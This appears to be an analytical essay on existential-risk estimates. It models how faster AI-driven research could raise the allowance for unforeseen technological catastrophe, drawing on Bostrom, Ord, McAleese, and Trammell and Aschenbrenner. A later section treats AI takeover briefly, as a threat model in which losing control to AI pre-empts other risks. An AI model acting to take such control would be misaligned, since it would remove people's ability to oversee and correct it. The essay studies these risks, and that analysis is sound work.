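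The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

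Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any science student could eventually have worked out how to destroy a city, and no government could have stopped people from getting the materials.

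Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it gives limited support to a larger allowance, because it is about devastation, which can fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's people or more than halves the world's economic output for over a decade. He also defines an existential version of the hypothesis, but sets it aside. The argument from timelines also needs a chance of disaster per draw, which the hypothesis doesn't provide, since it could be true even if the first black ball were a thousand years of progress away.

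Many of Bostrom's examples, such as homemade bioweapons, would also belong in a row that tallies already have. His accidents fit the unforeseen row better. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. The bomb produced 15 because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Nine years earlier, other calculations had correctly shown that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the scientists had made a mistake as easy as the lithium one, they would have ended life on Earth by accident.

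People have invented a vast number of things without destroying themselves, which is some evidence that black balls are rare. But the record of powerful technologies is too short to rule out a risk of a few per cent per century. It seems reasonable to accept that new technologies carry some unforeseen risk and to use Ord's estimate of its size, since we have no better one.

### A model of faster progress

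A simple model shows what the other premises imply. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose each year of ordinary progress brings the same small risk, h, and a year at ten times the usual pace counts as ten years of progress. Then:

risk = 1 − exp(−h × years of progress)

The formula uses an exponential because a catastrophe can happen only once. If the risk over 100 ordinary years is Ord's 1 in 30, then exp(−100h) equals 29/30, so 100h is 0.0339 and h is 0.000339, or about 0.034% a year.

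If AI makes progress ten times as fast for one decade, the century contains 90 ordinary years and 10 fast ones, equivalent to 90 + 100 = 190 ordinary years of progress. The risk is then 1 − exp(−0.000339 × 190), or 6.2%. It would be the same whether the fast decade began in 2030 or 2080, because the total progress over the century would be the same.

The date matters if the faster pace lasts:

| Pace of progress | Years of progress in the century | Unforeseen risk |
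|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 100 | 3.3% |
| Ten times as fast for one decade, whenever it falls | 90 + 100 = 190 | 6.2% |
| Ten times as fast from year 50 onwards | 50 + 500 = 550 | 17% |
| Ten times as fast from year 20 onwards | 20 + 800 = 820 | 24% |

In this model, earlier AI raises the risk only if the speed-up continues, or if shorter timelines make a fast decade more likely within the century. The two lower rows are hard to believe because they require progress to stay at ten times its usual pace for 50 or 80 years, even though new ideas get harder to find. The case for a century of progress in a decade doesn't show that this pace could last that long.

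Even the 6.2% could be too high. The fast decade might use up discoveries that people would otherwise have made later in the century, leaving progress slower than usual afterwards. If AI brought forward the whole century's discoveries and found few others, the total would still be close to 100 years of progress. Hazards that need long experiments may also arrive only two or three times as fast. A decade at three times the usual pace gives 90 + 30 = 120 years of progress and a risk of 4.0%.

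### What Ord had already assumed

The model so far treats Ord's 1 in 30 as the risk from a century of ordinary progress. But in the same table he assumed a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity. If he also allowed for faster discovery, his figure already includes part of the increase, and adding the full increase would count that part twice.

Suppose Ord's allowance assumed a 50% chance of one fast decade. The value of h then has to satisfy:

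0.5 × (1 − exp(−100h)) + 0.5 × (1 − exp(−190h)) = 1/30

This gives h = 0.000234. The risk is 2.31% in a century without a fast decade and 4.35% in a century with one, and the average is Ord's 3.3%. If shorter timelines raise the chance of a fast decade from 50% to 90%, the new allowance is:

0.1 × 2.31% + 0.9 × 4.35% = 4.1%

This would raise the allowance from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 24, a small change for an estimate that Ord says could be wrong by a factor of three. Even if the fast decade were certain, the allowance would rise only to 4.35%, or about 1 in 23.

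Ord may not have allowed for faster discovery at all. He didn't mention the pace of future research when he explained his 1 in 30 estimate to Wiblin and colleagues. If he left it out, a 90% chance of a fast decade would give 0.1 × 3.3% + 0.9 × 6.2%, or 5.9%. An author who revises the estimate for shorter timelines should therefore first say which timelines the old one was based on. Ord never did this for the unforeseen row, so the same news about AI could justify either 4.1% or 5.9%.

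### Whether each technology stays as dangerous

People might also handle new technologies more safely as AI improves. But this would fully offset the added risk from a decade at ten times the usual pace only if each technology that arrived in that decade carried at most a tenth of the usual risk (90 + 100 × 0.1 = 100).

There are economic reasons to expect some improvement. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) reviews models in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. He cites evidence that rich countries have moved this way for decades, such as the growing share of research spending that goes to health.

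Clancy also examines forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of people within five years:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The experts' forecast rises by 6.8 percentage points in the 20 years after 2030, but by only 2.3 points in the 50 years after that. That is about 0.34 points a year, then 0.05, so the experts seem to expect a dangerous period that eventually ends. The superforecasters' yearly increase hardly changes, at 0.06 points before 2050 and 0.05 after.

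But these forecasts concern a danger that people have named and can prepare for. Nobody is building a defence against an unforeseen hazard, so it would be optimistic to assume the same decline in the row for unforeseen risk.

Faster progress could also make each technology more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything else, including human thought. A century of change in a decade would be like an ordinary century in which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite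 different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of acceleration to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe significantly for many years. They don't claim that fast progress is worse overall, and they stress that technology can protect people too. But defences take time to reach everybody. If a defence takes 20 years to research at the usual pace and then five years to distribute, people are exposed to each new hazard for 25 years. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but distribution takes as long as before, they are exposed for seven years.

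Each hazard is then dangerous for 28% as long, but ten times as many hazards arrive each year. If an ordinary year brings one hazard, people live with 25 undefended hazards at a time at the usual pace and 70 at the faster pace. If the risk from each hazard is proportional to how long people are exposed to it, the fast decade counts as 28 ordinary years instead of 100, and the century's risk is 3.9%. In this example the allowance still rises a little, even though each technology becomes less dangerous.

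AI could also shorten the time before a new hazard reaches people who want to misuse it. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first be so difficult that only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. In those few years, employers can screen their staff and governments can prepare more lasting safeguards. If AI systems become good at teaching difficult techniques to novices, there will be less time for both. The Active Site trial found no sign of this with models from mid-2025.

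### State risks and step risks

The model's result that the date of a fast decade doesn't matter depends on an unstated assumption about how technologies do harm. Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, like the risk of flooding for somebody who lives beside a river. A step risk comes once, during a transition, like the risk of an operation. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI system is a step risk.

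The model assumes that each year of progress adds its share of risk once, and that the discoveries pose no risk afterwards. This is reasonable for a physics experiment that might go wrong the first time somebody runs it, but a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous until people have a defence against it.

Suppose instead that nobody ever finds a defence, so each year of progress adds a fixed amount to the risk in every later year. With the risk in an ordinary century again at 3.3%, one decade at ten times the pace now gives:

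- 8.2% if it falls in years 11 to 20;
- 4.2% if it falls in years 81 to 90.

A decade of fast progress is worse if it comes early, because people then live with what it produced for 80 years instead of 10. This is a better argument for raising the allowance than centuries of progress at ten times the usual pace, since it requires only one fast decade. But it also depends on the hazards lasting, and an early fast decade leaves more time to find defences.

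### McAleese on delaying AI

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction to ask whether humanity should want superintelligent AI sooner or later. He guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this chance by about one percentage point.

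Waiting would leave humanity facing other dangers for longer without an aligned system to help. McAleese first adds up the state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards, which come to about 0.003% a year on Ord's figures. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

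New technologies other than AI are more of a problem. McAleese treats them as step risks and combines Ord's rows for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks:

1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) = 8.4%

He rounds this to 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligent system could probably help humanity through these transitions. If it came first, humanity would have to survive only the transition to AI without its help, but if it came last, humanity would have to survive all the others without it too. McAleese considers this the strongest argument for hurrying.

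He says the argument's weakness is that hurrying leaves less time to align the AI system. He concludes that faster AI might reduce total risk if the risk from other technologies is higher than the risk from AI or is rising, and that delay is better if the risk from other technologies is relatively low or falling. He adds that with delay, computer hardware would become cheaper, so more groups could build a superintelligent system at once, and a war could make cooperation harder, but later generations might be better at solving the problem.

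McAleese's numbers support delay more clearly than his conclusion does. Spread evenly over a century, the 8.4% risk from other dangers is about 0.08 percentage points a year. He thinks a year of alignment research removes a full percentage point, about twelve times as much. Hurrying would be better only if research achieved far less than he expects or the other dangers were concentrated in the next few decades. Either is possible, since he considers an error of a factor of ten acceptable in estimates like these.

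AI-discovered hazards also weaken the case for developing AI quickly, which assumes that AI can get ahead of other dangerous technologies without speeding them up. An AI system that can do research will bring some of those technologies forward, and it may do so before anybody has built an aligned superintelligent system that could protect people from them. Humanity would then face many of the same transitions sooner.

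McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could reduce the unforeseen risk without changing when AI arrives. It is hard to apply to hazards nobody has named, because people have to know which technologies to slow down. Bostrom admits that the idea makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. Clancy quotes John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs" because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together.

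### More risk, or the same risk sooner

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask how speeding up all technology would change the chance that a human-made existential catastrophe ever happens. They argue that people who care about humanity's survival should usually welcome faster technological progress.

In their simplest model, all risk is state risk, so each level of technology has its own yearly risk. Faster progress means less time at each level. If advanced technology eventually makes the yearly risk fall towards zero fast enough, humanity can survive, and speeding up improves its chances. If the risk never falls far enough, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Stopping progress does not help, because humanity would then live with today's dangers for ever.

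Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic explanation for why the risk might fall. As people grow richer, a government that weighs costs and benefits sensibly will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, much as pollution can rise and then fall as a country develops. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is now 0.1% and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

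The result is less clear for transition risk, their term for risk that comes from developing technology rather than having it. They let the yearly risk depend on the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, each dangerous experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way. The economist Charles Jones compared this to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger more often doesn't change the risk of each shot, so going faster only brings the danger forward. Running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous if ζ is above 1 and less dangerous if it is below 1.

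The simple model of the century's risk is the Russian roulette case. The next table applies other values of ζ to a century with one decade at ten times the usual pace, which reaches the technology that 190 ordinary years would have produced:

| ζ | The fast decade counts as | Risk this century | Change from making the same progress at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 ordinary years | 4.0% | Falls from 6.2% |
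| 1 | 100 ordinary years | 6.2% | None |
| 1.5 | 316 ordinary years | 12.9% | Rises from 6.2% |

When ζ is 0.5, the fast decade raises this century's risk from 3.3% to 4.0% but lowers the total risk incurred in reaching that level of technology from 6.2% to 4.0%. Both can happen because, at the usual pace, part of the 6.2% would come after the century ends. A tally with a fixed end date should show the increase, even though humanity's long-term prospects have improved.

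The argument from timelines holds for Ord's allowance even if, as people sometimes object, AI only brings forward risks that humanity would have faced anyway. The allowance covers a hundred years, and a disaster that moves from 2150 to 2080 moves into that period. But the objection is a good reason not to treat a higher allowance as proof that slowing down would make humanity safer.

Sensible policy can make acceleration safer still. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once people are already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever:

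ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and β measures how steeply the risk falls when they give up some consumption. If both are 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1. But the formula assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases does this, but each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore describe the overall effect on transition risk as ambiguous.

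Their more optimistic results also assume either that everything that affects the risk speeds up together or that governments respond well. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-run survival can then fall to zero. The effect of AI may be closer to this counterexample, since AI can speed up research far more easily than it can speed up parliaments and treaties.

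In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". That is a good argument against stopping all progress, but it doesn't show that ten times the usual pace is safe. The conclusions have also depended on the model. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, found some strong objections to it and advised readers not to change their views much. Trammell contributed to that critique before he became a co-author of the paper.

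Clancy finds that the answer for biology depends on whose forecasts one trusts. The experts' tournament forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures and values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures would have to value the future enormously more to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

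### When an AI catastrophe comes first

Four effects could lower the allowance as AI timelines shorten. One is pre-emption, where an AI takeover happens before an unforeseen technology can do damage. Pre-emption matters if each row of the tally gives the chance that its catastrophe happens before any of the others.

Suppose the AI system that starts the fast decade also brings Ord's 20% chance that humanity loses control, and that the loss would come at the start of the decade. Unforeseen hazards after that point can destroy humanity's potential only in the remaining 80% of cases:

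- If the fast decade starts after year 20, the allowance is 0.68% + 0.8 × 5.56% = 5.1%.
- If it starts after year 80, the allowance is 2.68% + 0.8 × 3.56% = 5.5%.

Without pre-emption, both figures would be 6.2%. Earlier AI makes the unforeseen row slightly smaller here without making anyone safer, because the chance of losing control is still 20% and the loss would come 60 years sooner. An author who lowers the allowance for this reason should check that the AI row includes the takeover.

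### When aligned AI ends the danger

McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligent system would be powerful enough to eliminate all further existential risks. Suppose AI goes well and such a system does this at the end of the fast decade. If that decade falls in years 11 to 20, people live through 10 + 100 = 110 years of progress before the danger ends, and the risk is 3.7%. If it falls in years 51 to 60, they live through 50 + 100 = 150 years of progress, and the risk is 5.0%.

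Anyone confident that AI will end the danger should therefore lower the allowance when timelines shorten. The allowance still doesn't fall below Ord's 3.3%, because the fast decade alone contains a century's worth of progress.

This confidence seems hard to justify. An aligned system does what its operators want, and they might not let it police every laboratory in the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. If so, the most dangerous part of the fast decade could come before the expected protection exists.

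### When somebody names the hazard in time

AI might also warn people about hazards before anybody can build them. Scientists gave such a warning about mirror life, and AI systems that read the whole scientific literature could produce more. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for unnamed hazards by systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, because analysts tend to infer future risks only from past experience and can't assign a probability to a harm they haven't thought of.

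The effect on the allowance depends on when the warning comes. A warning that comes before an author writes a tally only moves the hazard from the allowance to a named row. A later warning gives people time to prepare for a hazard that the allowance covers, which lowers the risk itself.

Faster progress shortens the time people have to prepare for a hazard after a warning. If building the hazard takes 20 years of work at the usual pace, they have 20 years to prepare, but at ten times that pace they have only two. A warning can also attract people who want to use the hazard. Bostrom imagines Szilard discovering that nuclear bombs are easy to make. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret.

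### When AI's discoveries count as AI risk

The last effect is only a matter of classification. If an author counts hazards by origin, the unforeseen row no longer includes those that AI discovers. Suppose AI discovers every hazard in the fast decade and none in the other 90 years. The unforeseen row then covers only 90 years of ordinary progress and falls to 3.0%, although the total risk from unforeseen technologies is 6.2%. If the speed-up instead lasts from year 20 to the end of the century, the row falls to 0.7% while the total rises to 24%.

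This is harmless if the author adds the missing points to the AI row, but the total will be too low if the author keeps Ord's 10% for AI.

### When to raise the allowance, keep it or lower it

For a tally that covers a fixed century and doesn't count by origin, shorter AI timelines should raise the allowance if faster research reaches technologies that can cause a catastrophe, safety doesn't improve enough to compensate, and at least one of these is true:

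- a large speed-up is more likely to happen within the century than the author had assumed;
- the speed-up will last for decades, so that an earlier start means more progress by the end of the century;
- the new hazards will stay dangerous for decades, so that an earlier start means longer exposure.

The allowance should stay about the same if the author had already assumed a short speed-up and only its date has changed, provided that hazards do their damage soon after they appear or not at all. It should also stay the same if AI mainly speeds up fields such as pure mathematics, or only makes discoveries that people would otherwise have made later in the century.

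The allowance for unforeseen risk should fall if earlier AI is likely to bring lasting protection soon enough to outweigh the extra hazards. It should also fall if an AI takeover would pre-empt more of the unforeseen risk, or if the tally counts hazards that AI helps to discover in its AI row instead. In these last two cases, the smaller allowance would not mean that people are safer.

A modest increase seems right for most authors who classify hazards as Ord does. With a 90% chance of one fast decade, the simple model gives between 4.1% and 5.9%, depending on how much of the speed-up Ord had already included. Slower experiments and better defences would reduce these figures, while hazards that stay dangerous for decades would raise them. An allowance of 10% or more would need a further reason, such as a speed-up that lasts for decades or experiments that become much more dangerous when people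 run many at once.
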